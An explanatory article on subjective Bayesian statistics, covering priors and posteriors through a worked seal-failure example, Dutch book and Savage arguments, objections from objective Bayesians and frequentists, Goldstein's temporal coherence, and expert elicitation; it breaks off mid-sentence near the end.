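# Subjective Bayesian methods: combining expert judgement with data to make decisions

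## What a subjective Bayesian analysis is

Subjective Bayesian analysis is an approach to statistics that uses probabilities to express what a particular person believes. The analyst writes down what informed people think about an unknown quantity, revises that opinion in light of the available data using a theorem of probability called Bayes' rule, and uses the revised opinion to make any necessary decision. The approach is most attractive when data are few and the decision must be made before more can be collected, as in a trial with a few dozen patients or a search for an aircraft on the ocean floor. Goldstein writes in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* that the ideas behind the approach are very simple but that putting them into practice is very challenging.

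### Probability as one person's opinion

A subjective (or personal) probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a particular person believes something, given what that person knows. Unlike a frequency, such as how often a fair die shows a six, it applies naturally to questions that come up only once, such as where a missing aircraft lies. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) explains how to measure one by comparison with a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls, identical except that some are red. If rain tomorrow seems to you exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball when 30 of the 100 are red, your probability of rain is 0.30. Someone who has seen a better forecast may say 0.60 without either of you having made a mistake. Lindley therefore considers it wrong to speak of *the* probability of an event, because a probability belongs to a person and means little unless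 that person's knowledge is also stated.

One reason to express uncertainty in numbers is that everyday words such as "might" and "likely" can mislead, as Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* points out. Lindley gives a more practical reason. Real problems contain several uncertainties at once, and we can combine them by adding and multiplying numbers, which we cannot do with words. The numbers are personal, but a person's probabilities should also be coherent, that is, consistent with one another under the rules of probability.

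The mathematics is much older than the subjective interpretation. Thomas Bayes, an English minister, solved a special case of the theorem in an essay published in 1763, after his death, and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a fuller version from 1774. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, traces how their method dominated statistics into the twentieth century, then lost ground to the significance tests and confidence intervals of Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. These newer methods attach no probabilities to hypotheses or unknown quantities. In the same years, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out what it would mean to treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Few statisticians took notice until the American Leonard Jimmie Savage published a book on the subject in 1954, and Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian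 issues in the 1950s*, describes Savage as a lonely voice for much of that decade. Lindley, who became one of the most persistent advocates in Britain, began as a frequentist (someone who interprets probability as long-run frequency) and took years to change his mind.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Call the unknown quantity θ. The prior is the probability distribution that describes someone's belief about θ before they use the data at hand. The likelihood states how probable the observed data are under each possible value of θ. The posterior is the distribution for θ after the data have done their work on the prior, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

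p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The vertical bar means "given". The posterior for each value of θ is the prior times the likelihood, divided by p(data), a single number that makes the results add up to 1. This shifts weight from values of θ that make the data improbable to values that make them probable.

In an invented example, a company is considering a new seal for its pumps. The old seal has a known yearly failure probability of 0.20, but the new seal's probability, θ, is unknown. An engineer familiar with similar designs expects θ to be lower, and careful questioning has turned that opinion into a Beta(2,18) distribution for θ.

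A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on two settings, a and b. Its mean is a/(a+b), here 2/20, or 0.10. The engineer's curve peaks a little below 0.06 and falls slowly to the right, which gives a probability of about 0.08 that the new seal is worse than the old one.

The company then tests ten of the new seals for a year, and three fail. For two candidate values of θ, 0.10 and 0.30, the probability of exactly three failures in ten is 0.057 and 0.267 respectively, so the result is 4.6 times as probable under 0.30. Before the test, the engineer held 0.10 to be about 24 times as plausible as 0.30. Dividing 24 by 4.6 gives about five, so the engineer should still favour 0.10 over 0.30, but with considerably less confidence.

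Bayes' rule makes this comparison for all values of θ at once, and with a Beta prior the calculation reduces to addition. The Beta(2,18) density is proportional to θ(1−θ)^17, and the likelihood of three failures and seven survivals is proportional to θ^3(1−θ)^7. Their product is proportional to θ^4(1−θ)^24, which is the Beta(5,25) density up to a constant. In general, a Beta(a,b) prior gives a Beta(a + failures, b + survivals) posterior. The engineer's posterior mean is 5/30, or 0.167.

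The company could instead have updated after each seal, using each posterior as the prior for the next test. As Lindley put it, "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior." The final posterior would be the same whatever order the results came in, because the engineer regards the ten results as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

### How much the prior counts

The addition rule suggests a way to measure the strength of an opinion. A Beta(a,b) prior has the same effect as a record of a failures and b survivals, so its effective sample size is a+b observations, which is 20 seals for the engineer's opinion. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) gives a second justification, which is that the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed rate, weighted by their sample sizes. For the seals, the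 engineer's judgement gets twice the weight of the test, and the posterior mean is (20/30) × 0.10 + (10/30) × 0.30 = 0.167, as before.

Outside a few simple models, the number of observations a prior is worth is less definite. For normally distributed measurements with one heavy-tailed prior, Neuenschwander and colleagues compared several published methods and their own, which gave answers from 33 to 133 observations. A prior built from past patients is worth fewer observations than the number of patients, because trials differ from one another in unknown ways.

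Suppose a colleague at the company ignores the engineer's opinion and starts from Beta(1,1), a flat prior under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After the same ten seals, the colleague's posterior is Beta(4,8), with mean 0.333. This is above the observed failure rate of 0.30 because even the flat prior has a mean of 0.50 and carries the weight of two seals. The disagreement matters to the company because the probability that the new seal is better than the old one is about 0.72 under the engineer's posterior and about 0.16 under the colleague's.

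Give both of them a much larger test, in which 300 of 1,000 seals fail, and the gap all but disappears.

| Prior | Mean before testing | After 3 failures in 10 | After 300 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's, Beta(2,18) | 0.10 | Beta(5,25), mean 0.167 | Beta(302,718), mean 0.296 |
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | Beta(4,8), mean 0.333 | Beta(301,701), mean 0.300 |

The engineer's 20 imaginary seals are now under 2 per cent of the total, and both people are practically certain that the new seal is worse than the old. In general, the prior can settle the conclusion when data are scarce, but its influence fades as data accumulate. Lindley thought ordinary science works this way, with researchers starting from different opinions, arguing, and coming to agree as experiments accumulate, so that what looks like objectivity is really consensus.

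How fast the prior fades depends on the prior. Savage wrote in a 1957 message, since published by Stigler, that he was firmly convinced extrasensory perception does not exist and would need tremendous amounts of contrary data to change his mind. A strong prior can also be foolish. Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, imagines an investigator so sure of a new cancer drug that the prior for its response rate is Beta(80,20), which has a mean of 0.80 and carries as much weight as data from 100 patients. If the drug then failed in all 20 patients of a small trial, the posterior mean would still be 0.67. If a prior gives some value a probability of exactly zero, no data can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

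Goldstein uses two experiments to show why anyone would want a prior to have this much influence. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she is right about nine cups out of ten. Harry says he can foresee coin flips, and he is right about nine flips out of ten. A standard analysis that looks only at the counts treats the two results identically. Goldstein was fairly convinced by Joan but not by Harry, and that difference belongs in the prior, where other people can see and dispute it. Some of Goldstein's students thought it perfectly reasonable that Harry might have this ability.

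The analyst updates a whole distribution, not just a single best guess. The philosopher Karl Popper missed this in 1958 when he tried to refute subjective probability. He observed that a person may give a coin a probability of one half of landing heads before seeing any tosses, and still give it one half after a million evenly balanced ones, as though the tosses had taught them nothing. Savage replied that the two states of mind give different probabilities for two heads in a row. After the million tosses, that probability is one quarter. For someone who has seen no tosses and has a flat prior over the coin's bias, it is one third, because the first head is itself evidence that the coin favours heads. Similarly, in the seals example, a second engineer with a Beta(200,1800) prior would share the first engineer's prior mean of 0.10, but three failures in ten would raise the second engineer's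 mean only to 0.101.

### The likelihood is a judgement too

The analyst has to choose the likelihood as well as the prior, although most disputes over subjective methods concern the prior. The calculation for the seals assumed that they all share one failure probability and that, given that probability, they fail independently. If all ten came from one production batch with a faulty mould, that assumption is wrong and the tests provide less information about the design than the calculation implies. It also assumed that a year on the test rig resembles a year in a pump. None of these assumptions comes from the data. An engineer who knows the factory might reject them all, and the posterior would then change even if the prior stayed the same.

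In real analyses, the choice of likelihood or prior can have a large enough effect to matter. In 1964, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a study of the *Federalist* papers, American political essays of the 1780s, some of which might be by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. They compared how often each writer used certain words. Fienberg (2006), in *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?*, recalls that the likelihood mattered in this study. The odds on authorship shifted for several papers when Mosteller and Wallace replaced a Poisson model of word counts with a negative binomial one, which allows a writer's usage to vary more from passage to passage. Fienberg contrasts this with election-night forecasting at the American network NBC in the 1960s and 1970s, where the statisticians had several priors ready, each based on past elections, and their choice among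 them was often crucial in close races.

So the distinction between "assumption" and "model" is less sharp than the usual complaint about priors implies. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds that statisticians who would never call themselves Bayesian often fit models with a penalty on extreme estimates, and that this penalty acts as a prior, though nobody calls it one. The likelihood therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the prior, although a bad prior can still do harm.

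### The stages of an applied analysis

Once there is a prior and a likelihood, a computer can do the updating, and most of the work is in the other steps. First, a facilitator, who runs the session and supplies no judgements, questions experts by a structured procedure called elicitation and expresses their answers as a distribution, the elicited prior. *elicito* (2025), which presents a software package for this work, divides elicitation alone into four steps, starting with the choice of experts and of what to ask them. If there are several experts, the analyst must combine their opinions, for instance by pooling, which merges the distributions by a formula. The analyst then builds a model that links the quantity the experts judged to data that can be collected. After that, the analyst checks whether the data fell in a range that the prior and the model had made reasonably probable, and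 whether another defensible prior would change the answer. The final step is to choose an action, usually the one with the smallest expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the posterior. In practice, analysts return to earlier steps. Goldstein could not remember a single non-trivial Bayesian analysis that had followed the textbook formalism, because by the time the data arrive the analysts have read more, thought harder about the problem, and changed their minds for reasons that were never in the model.

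## The case for personal probabilities and the case against

People can hold opinions that break the rules of probability. For example, someone might give tomorrow a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of staying dry. Subjectivists argue that this is a mistake whether or not it rains, and their best-known argument uses bets.

### Bets that lose for certain

In the betting argument, your probability of rain tomorrow is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it does not. Someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each. The two tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one pays $1, so this person loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Someone who gives 0.4 to each loses the same amount by selling both tickets for 80 cents and paying out $1. The philosopher Alan Hajek defines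 a Dutch book as a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss.

Conditional bets provide a similar defence of the multiplication rule. A ticket on "wind, given rain" pays $1 if there is both rain and wind, and the seller refunds the price if it stays dry. Suppose your probabilities are 0.5 for rain and 0.4 for wind given rain, which imply 0.20 for both together, but you say 0.30. A bookmaker sells you a $1 ticket on both for 30 cents, buys a conditional ticket from you for 40 cents, and buys a ticket from you for 20 cents that pays 40 cents if it rains. You are now 30 cents ahead. If it stays dry, you refund 40 cents. If it rains, you owe 40 cents on the rain ticket, and the other two tickets cancel out. Either way, you lose 10 cents.

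De Finetti proved that a person avoids every Dutch book exactly when their betting prices obey the rules of probability, as Lindley explains. He also had a version without a bookmaker, in which you state a number x for an event and receive a penalty of (x − 1)² if it happens and x² if it does not. Stating 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain gives a total penalty of 0.52 whatever happens, while stating 0.5 for each gives 0.50. Kadane (2006) finds the argument appealing partly because avoiding sure loss explains why probability has the rules it does, which the usual textbook treatments leave unexplained.

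People can refuse to bet, so the sure-loss argument is more convincing as a test of consistency than as a warning about money. The two weather tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the person has valued them at $1.20. Ramsey mentioned the risk of sure loss only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and there is still confusion about what he meant it to show.

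The assumption of a single price for buying and selling is harder to defend. A cautious person might pay no more than 45 cents for a ticket and sell it for no less than 50. Peter Walley built a theory of such intervals, and Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, calls the foundational arguments for using them compelling. But the conclusions are also intervals, often too wide to use.

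Coherence is also a weak requirement. Berger points out that always estimating an unknown positive quantity as 17.35426 is coherent. The engineer with the Beta(2,18) prior and the colleague with the flat prior are both coherent, and the betting argument gives no reason to prefer either.

### Savage's route through preferences

Savage reached the same rules by asking how a sensible person chooses between actions. In his theory, an action attaches a consequence to each way the world might be, and the person ranks all available actions. He laid down conditions, or axioms, that the ranking should satisfy. The most famous is the sure-thing principle, which implies that if you would buy a property whichever party wins the next election, you should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that anyone whose ranking satisfies all the axioms must choose as if they had one set of probabilities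 and one scale of values, called utilities, and always took the action with the highest expected utility.

Personal probabilities are derived from a person's choices. If you would rather have a prize depend on event A than on event B, you consider A more likely. Lindley uses the next person to come through a door to illustrate one of the conditions these comparisons should meet. If you think a non-white woman more likely than a non-white man, and a white woman more likely than a white man, you would look foolish if you thought a man more likely than a woman.

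Some people see nothing foolish in choices that violate Savage's axioms. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because adding yellow to each side of the first comparison should not reverse it. Savage's defenders reply that the axioms describe how to decide well, and that people who notice the conflict should revise one of their choices. Critics consider the choices a reasonable response to knowing so little about the black balls, which again suggests using intervals instead of single probabilities. The strength of Savage's theorem as an argument therefore depends on whether the reader accepts its axioms.

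### Exchangeability and the "unknown chance"

The seal's failure probability θ raises a difficulty for anyone who defines probability through bets, because nobody will ever observe θ and so no bet on it can be settled. De Finetti's answer, which he set out at length in *La prévision* (1937), starts with opinions about the seals themselves. Write 1 for a seal that fails and 0 for one that survives, and suppose the engineer regards the sequence as exchangeable, so that any two sequences with the same number of failures are equally probable. If the sequence could continue without end, then there is a distribution p(θ) such that, for every n,

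P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ p(θ) dθ

where s is the number of failures among the n seals. The right-hand side is what one would write down for independent trials with an unknown chance θ and a prior p(θ). The engineer does not have to believe that such a chance exists. Judging the order irrelevant is enough to make the engineer's opinions behave as if it did.

With the Beta(2,18) prior, for example, the formula gives a probability of 0.10 that the first seal fails and 0.014 that the first two both fail. If the engineer were certain that θ was 0.10, the probability that both fail would be 0.010. The two figures differ because an engineer who is uncertain about θ learns from the first failure, which raises the probability of a second from 0.10 to 3/21, or 0.143.

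Goldstein, a strong supporter of the theorem, points out in a set of slides called *Temporal coherence* that using it requires a person to have opinions about every possible set of outcomes for samples of every size. The theorem also requires an endless sequence, and can fail without one. If a box of ten seals contains exactly one dud, the order of testing carries no information, but one failure makes a second impossible, and no prior on θ reproduces that.

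Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, raise a more practical objection. Suppose someone judges a series exchangeable and then observes twenty zeroes, twenty ones and ten more zeroes. Almost anyone would suspect that the order matters. But a person who started with a flat prior and updates by Bayes' rule will give the next result a probability of 21/52, or 0.40, of being a one, the same as if the ones had been scattered at random. They could coherently avoid this only by having given non-exchangeable patterns some probability before seeing the data.

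### Nine right out of ten

Two examples show how the argument applies to science. Joan gets nine out of ten right when tasting tea, and Harry gets nine out of ten right when forecasting coin tosses. Someone who was only guessing would have an 11 in 1,024 chance of doing at least that well. To explain why Joan is more convincing than Harry, Goldstein asks us to judge the probability that each is only guessing and, if they are not, a distribution for how often they would be right.

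Suppose that anyone who is not guessing is equally likely to have any success rate from one half to one. Getting nine out of ten right is then 18.5 times as probable for someone with a real ability as for someone who is guessing. A reader who gave Joan an even chance of having a real ability should now raise that probability to 0.95. If that reader gave Harry one chance in 10,000, the same result raises it only to about one in 540.

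Goldstein would also include the possibility that Harry is cheating or that the experiment has a flaw. If this possibility has a prior probability of one in 100 and produces successes at the same rates as real foresight, the posterior probabilities are about 84 per cent for guessing, 16 per cent for cheating or a flaw, and 0.16 per cent for extrasensory perception. More coin flips would not help Harry much, because each success is as probable under cheating or a flaw as under foresight. Cheating or a flaw would stay 100 times as probable as foresight, however many successes he had. Only a more tightly controlled experiment could change that, and an analyst can work this out before spending money on flips.

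A scientist who publishes has to persuade people with other priors. Goldstein therefore proposes reporting the range of posteriors produced by the reasonable priors in the scientific community, and counting a case as proven only if the evidence would convince everyone in that range. If readers' priors for Joan run from 0.2 to 0.8, their posteriors run from 0.82 to 0.99, so they nearly agree. If their priors for Harry run from one in a million to one half, their posteriors run from about 0.00002 to 0.95, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. Trial statisticians do something similar with sceptical and enthusiastic priors.

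The weak point is the word "reasonable", because whoever decides which priors are reasonable also decides how wide the range will be, although that decision is at least made openly. Goldstein's students were not unusual in taking Harry seriously. He cites a magazine report in which around 60 per cent of college graduates appear to believe in extrasensory perception. Goldstein concedes that scientists rarely follow the procedure.

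### Problems with no other analysis

Goldstein goes further, saying that a subjective analysis has "no real alternatives" for large practical problems such as testing complex software or forecasting from a computer model of a physical system. His clearest example is the climate. Running a simulator many times shows how the simulator behaves, but drawing a conclusion about the actual climate also requires a judgement of how far the simulator departs from it. The climate has no long series of repetitions from which to estimate that difference. In 2005 a Guardian editorial said the chance of the Gulf Stream shutting down was above 50 per cent. Goldstein was reasonably confident that no climate scientist had done the analysis needed to support such a number.

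This is a good argument that some problems cannot be solved without judgement, but it is not evidence that the judgement will be accurate. If the experts are badly wrong about how the simulator differs from the real climate, even a complete and coherent analysis will reproduce their error.

### Should science rest on opinion?

The oldest objection to personal probabilities is that a scientific conclusion should depend on the evidence and not on the opinions of whoever analyses it. Goldstein replies that analysing an experiment, such as reporting what happened in ten coin flips, is different from analysing the problem, such as whether Harry has a gift. Outside knowledge is clearly relevant to the question about Harry, and anyone who leaves it out is answering an easier question.

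Opinion also enters analyses that contain no prior. Gelman and Hennig list seven kinds of outside information that statisticians routinely use, including which variables to adjust for and how to treat outliers, and note that only one of them is usually called prior information. They also describe Laurie Davies's work on measurements of copper in drinking water, where three quite different distributions fit the data well but gave very different confidence intervals for the centre of the measurements.

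Goldstein illustrates the opposite danger with a British murder trial in which a judgement about independence was treated as fact. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like the defendant's was one in 73 million. The figure apparently came from squaring a chance of about one in 8,500 for a single death, which assumes that two deaths in one family are unrelated. The mother was wrongly imprisoned. Meadow later said that using the number had felt like quoting a radiologist's report.

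The objection still has some force because, as Gelman and Hennig point out, subjective priors are often overconfident in practice. Berger saw the same thing with engineers. Stating an opinion openly makes it easier to criticise, but it may be just as wrong as a hidden one.

### Berger's objective Bayes

James Berger accepts Bayes' rule but wants priors that do not depend on anyone's opinion. An objective Bayesian gets the prior from a formal rule, chosen so that the prior affects the answer as little as possible. For a failure probability, a common rule from Harold Jeffreys gives Beta(0.5, 0.5). With three failures in ten seals, the posterior is Beta(3.5, 7.5), with a mean of 0.318, compared with 0.167 for the engineer.

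Much of Berger's case is practical. Scientists and drug regulators want statistics to provide an impartial check, and most people who analyse data have no training in elicitation. Mossman, a psychiatrist, asked Berger for an interval for the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease, when the disease's frequency and the test's accuracy were only estimates. Berger suggested putting Jeffreys's prior on each of the three unknown proportions, drawing 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors, computing the answer for each set and keeping the middle 95 per cent. Mossman had it working in a spreadsheet within a few hours. In simulations with samples of 20, the intervals missed the true value on each side 2.2 to 2.9 per cent of the time, against an ideal of 2.5. In one setting, a standard method based on log odds missed 0.04 per cent of the time on one side and 4.4 per cent on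 the other.

Elicitation, by contrast, takes a lot of work. Berger worked on a fuel-economy study with about 3,000 unknown quantities, some of which had almost no data. The team questioned statistically trained engineers at great length, and at first different engineers' distributions almost never overlapped. The team still used formal priors rather than elicited ones for the vast majority of the quantities. Berger also doubts that subjective analysis is coherent in practice. If an expert states quantiles for θ and also predicts future data, the two sets of answers will almost certainly imply different priors, and the analyst then has to fill in the rest of the curve by convention.

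Berger admits that objective priors have coherence problems of their own. They can change with the model and even with the question being asked. For a single measurement x that is normally distributed around θ with known spread, almost any objective method will put the probability that θ lies below x at one half. A person who bets on that basis is open to a Dutch book. Berger concludes that the betting standard is too strict for a method meant to communicate the information in the data.

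Goldstein does not object to convenient priors, but he does object to calling the method "objective". In *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), he reserves that word for conclusions that any reasonable person would have to accept. Calling an analysis objective because the word carries weight with scientists is, he says, like advertising a money-back guarantee that does not exist. He would call the method "formal Bayes". O'Hagan was harsher. In *Science, subjectivity and software* (2006), he called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", while admitting that this was deliberately inflammatory.

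In practice the two camps are closer than that. Berger considers both kinds of analysis indispensable, and Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought it very likely that he and Goldstein would reach similar conclusions from the same data. But with only ten seals, the choice of prior still matters, and no formal rule can show that 0.318 is a better estimate than 0.167 for a company whose engineer knows something about seals.

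### Known error rates

Frequentists judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many uses. Bradley Efron argued in a 1986 article, "Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?", that frequentist methods were easier to apply and that Bayesians struggled to achieve the objectivity scientists wanted. Gelman and Hennig summarise the philosopher Deborah Mayo's detailed defence of error rates. On her account, a result is evidence against a discrepancy only if the test would probably have come out worse if the discrepancy were present. If none of the ten seals had failed, that would have been fairly good evidence against a failure probability of 0.20, because at least one of ten such seals would fail 89 per cent of the time. It would have been weak evidence against 0.10, where the figure is 65 per cent.

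The seal example also shows why the engineer might worry about error rates. After any result of the ten-seal test, the engineer can calculate a central 95 per cent interval from the posterior. Over repeated tests, this interval contains the true failure probability 99.8 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.10, but only 62 per cent of the time if it is 0.30. The prior improves accuracy where it is right but makes the interval less reliable where it is wrong.

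Goldstein accepts this kind of comparison but not the conclusion. For an important problem, he wants the best assessment of the case at hand. Suppose a careful analysis suggests that a drug is dangerous because very similar drugs have harmed people, but a frequentist test that ignores those drugs passes it. He doubts that a regulator would license the drug on the ground that errors average out over unrelated decisions. He also expects subjective intervals to be shorter and better centred in the long run, and says that analysts should monitor whether they are. The result depends on how good the experts are. If they are usually overconfident, frequentist guarantees offer real protection. This is one reason Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, argues that Bayesians need calibration as well as coherence.

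Error rates contain arbitrary elements too. In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (1990), Lindley objects that they depend on data that might have occurred but did not. Suppose Joan's only mistake came on the tenth cup. If the plan was to pour ten cups, a guesser would do at least this well with probability 0.011. If the plan was to stop at the first mistake, the probability is 0.002. The cups and the answers are the same, and a Bayesian with a given prior reaches the same posterior under both plans. Frequentists reply that the plan matters, because an experimenter who is free to stop whenever the results look good can produce impressive results by chance.

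Lindley also argues that holding the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent for every sample size is incoherent. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a small study, where a real effect would be one standard error above zero, and a study nine times as large, where it would be three standard errors above. One-sided tests at 5 per cent in both would miss a real effect 41.4 per cent of the time on average. Testing at 6.6 per cent in the small study and 3.3 per cent in the large one would reduce that to 40.8 per cent and also give slightly fewer false alarms.

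### Dropping the words

Gelman and Hennig would rather stop arguing about "subjective" and "objective". They suggest replacing objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. These qualities are compatible, so an analyst can openly choose a prior for a stated purpose and also check it against data.

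Mayo suggested that "objective" could mean having all the good qualities together. *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"* (2017), by Celeux, Jewson and colleagues, includes a comment agreeing that objectivity involves much more than the choice of prior but doubting that new terms will make matters clearer to everyday users. Goldstein has conceded that the label "subjective" may be unhelpful, since it matters more whether an analysis expresses one expert's view or a whole community's. The new terms are useful for describing a good analysis, but they don't determine whose prior the company should use for the seals.

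### What happens when opinions change

Goldstein's most serious criticism is of the subjective theory itself. Its basic betting argument covers only opinions held at one moment. Your probability of wind given rain is today's price for a bet on wind that is refunded if it stays dry. It need not match your opinion tomorrow, once you have seen the rain. Goldstein compares today's and tomorrow's opinions to those of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who could each be consistent while agreeing about nothing.

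The usual argument connecting them is a Dutch book spread over time, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In an example from Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), someone gives evidence T a probability of 0.2 and gives S a probability of 0.5 if T is true, but will move to 0.6 on learning T. A bookmaker sells this person a two-cent ticket that pays ten cents if T is true. The bookmaker also buys from them, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if S is true and is refunded if T is false. If T is false, the person loses the two cents spent on the first ticket. If T is true, the person gains eight cents on the first ticket but loses ten by buying back the ticket on S for 60 cents, so the net loss is again two cents.

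To arrange this, the bookmaker must know in advance how the person will respond to T. The argument therefore applies to planned rules for changing one's mind, and M-Phi's *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents it as a case for planning to condition. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, disputes even this, arguing that the theorems depend on assumptions about which evidence might arrive and that the arguments built on them are invalid. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, extends the theorems to evidence with a prior probability of zero and proves that one form of conditioning is the only rule that avoids a sure loss in the cases covered.

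Goldstein objects that real learning rarely follows a rule fixed beforehand. Suppose a technician mentions that all three failed seals came from the same damaged carton. The engineer never assigned a probability to that, so cannot use the theorem to update on it. Defining the posterior as what you should believe on learning the data "and nothing else" does not help, because learning nothing else is itself information that the original condition did not include. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) cites Goldstein's earlier observation that Bayesians abandon conditioning every time they revise a prior or a model after seeing data. The statistician Stephen Senn similarly argued in 2011 that the fully Bayesian approach is impressive but seems impossible to follow.

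Goldstein proposes a principle about the present, called temporal sure preference, instead of a rule for the future. If you are sure that at some later time you will prefer penalty A to penalty B, you should not prefer B to A now, even if you know nothing about why you will have that preference. The principle is hard to object to in ordinary cases, but Goldstein does not present it as a requirement of rationality. Someone who distrusts their own later judgement, as Jekyll might distrust Hyde's, can reject it.

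A surprising amount follows from it. De Finetti defined your expectation of a quantity X as the number c you would choose if you had to pay a penalty of (X − c)². Let Pₜ(X) be the expectation you will state at a later time t, and let F be any other number you will know by then. You are sure now that at time t you will prefer to pay according to Pₜ(X), because you will have chosen it with F available. By the principle, you must therefore expect Pₜ(X) to do at least as well as F today. Now suppose that, if three seals fail, you expect your later opinion to be 0.02 higher on average than the figure Bayes' rule gives. By your present beliefs, subtracting 0.02 from that later opinion would improve it, which is a contradiction. So

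Pₜ(X) = E(X | D) + R

where E(X | D) is the Bayesian answer for data D, and R is a remainder that you expect to be zero on average whatever the data turn out to be.

Bayes' rule thus becomes a forecast of your future judgement. The engineer's 0.167 is the best available prediction of what they will think after three failures. Their actual opinion may be 0.25 after they hear from the technician, or 0.12 if they learn that someone fitted the seals badly.

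The principle also divides the uncertainty into three parts. The variance of the engineer's Beta(2,18) prior is 0.0043, and the formal analysis of a ten-seal test is expected to resolve a third of it. Everything else the engineer learns by time t resolves some of the remainder, and the rest stays unknown. The calculation is more worth doing when the formal analysis resolves a larger share. Because the result holds for expectations generally, Goldstein can also use it to justify Bayes linear methods, which need only means, variances and covariances.

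All this assumes that the prior and the likelihood express what the person actually believes, which is seldom true of a large model. In *Posterior Belief Assessment*, Williamson and Goldstein (2015) analyse a computer model of the ocean, for which they had made many assumptions for convenience. One assumption about the model's error allowed reconstructed oceans that break the equations of fluid motion. They therefore repeat the analysis under other priors and likelihoods that seem about as good, and combine the answers with weights that reflect how each is expected to relate to the truth. They prove that the combination is expected to be at least as close to the analyst's eventual judgement as the original analysis was. The analyst must still supply the means, variances and covariances that set the weights, so the method replaces many doubtful judgements with fewer that are easier to think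 about.

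## Turning one expert's judgement into a probability distribution

An engineer can expect a new seal to fail less often than the old one without having a distribution such as Beta(2,18) in mind. To get a distribution from that belief, someone has to ask questions the engineer can answer, find a curve that fits the answers, and check that the engineer believes what the curve implies. In *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation*, Bockting (2026) distinguishes the expert and the facilitator from an analyst, who builds the statistical model and turns the answers into a prior. One person may be both facilitator and analyst.

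### Before the first question

The facilitator first makes sure that everyone means the same thing by "failure probability". A seal can burst or drip, a year can mean twelve months or 8,000 running hours, and a pump can carry water or acid. An engineer thinking of bursts and a manager thinking of drips could give very different figures without disagreeing. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing a thought experiment, a measurement that someone could make in principle but not in practice. The question about the seals might be: "Take 1,000 seals from normal production, fit them in our water pumps and run them for a year. How many will leak more than a litre a day?" According to the paper, writing clear questions takes more time and effort than anything else in most applications.

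Next, the facilitator gathers the evidence, such as service records for similar seals and the supplier's data, and gives the engineer time to read it. This evidence must not include the results of the ten-seal test. An engineer who already knew about the three failures would allow for them in the prior, and applying Bayes' rule would then count them a second time.

The engineer also needs some practice. The facilitator explains what a median and a quartile are and asks a few questions with known answers, such as how many pumps the company repaired last year. Engineers can then see how often the true answers fall outside their ranges before they give the judgements that will be used. This is easier in conversation. Bockting reports that questionnaires generally give worse results than meetings with a skilled facilitator, and Cooke and colleagues advise against simply posting them to a long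 list of experts.

### Parameters or observations

The facilitator can ask about the model's parameters, here θ, or about things the engineer could observe, such as the number of failures in a batch. The second approach is called predictive elicitation.

The main advantage of asking about observations is that experts know more about them than about parameters. A failure probability is easy enough to think about, but if the analyst's model lets the risk of failure rise with pressure, one parameter might be the change in the logarithm of the odds of failure for each extra bar. Few engineers have an opinion about that, though many could say how many seals out of 30 would fail at low pressure and how many at high pressure. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, give neural networks as the extreme case, since these can have thousands of parameters that mean nothing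 to anyone. Questions about observations can also be reused if the model changes, because they don't depend on how the analyst wrote it.

The disadvantage is that questions about observations reveal less about the parameter. The engineer will put the chance that a single seal fails at 0.10, but so will anyone else whose prior has a mean of 0.10, however sure they are. A question about ten seals is only a little better. Someone certain that θ is 0.10 should give a probability of 0.35 that none of the ten fails, while someone with a Beta(2,18) prior should give 0.42, and few people can judge probabilities finely enough for the facilitator to tell these apart. The difficulty arises because the answer reflects both chance variation in the ten seals and the engineer's uncertainty about θ.

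A large imaginary batch gets round this, because in 1,000 seals the luck nearly averages out and the proportion that fails is close to θ. The facilitator can also ask about hypothetical results. Suppose the engineer gives the first seal a 0.10 chance of failing and, if it does fail, raises the chance for the second to one in seven. For a Beta prior, these two answers determine the effective sample size:

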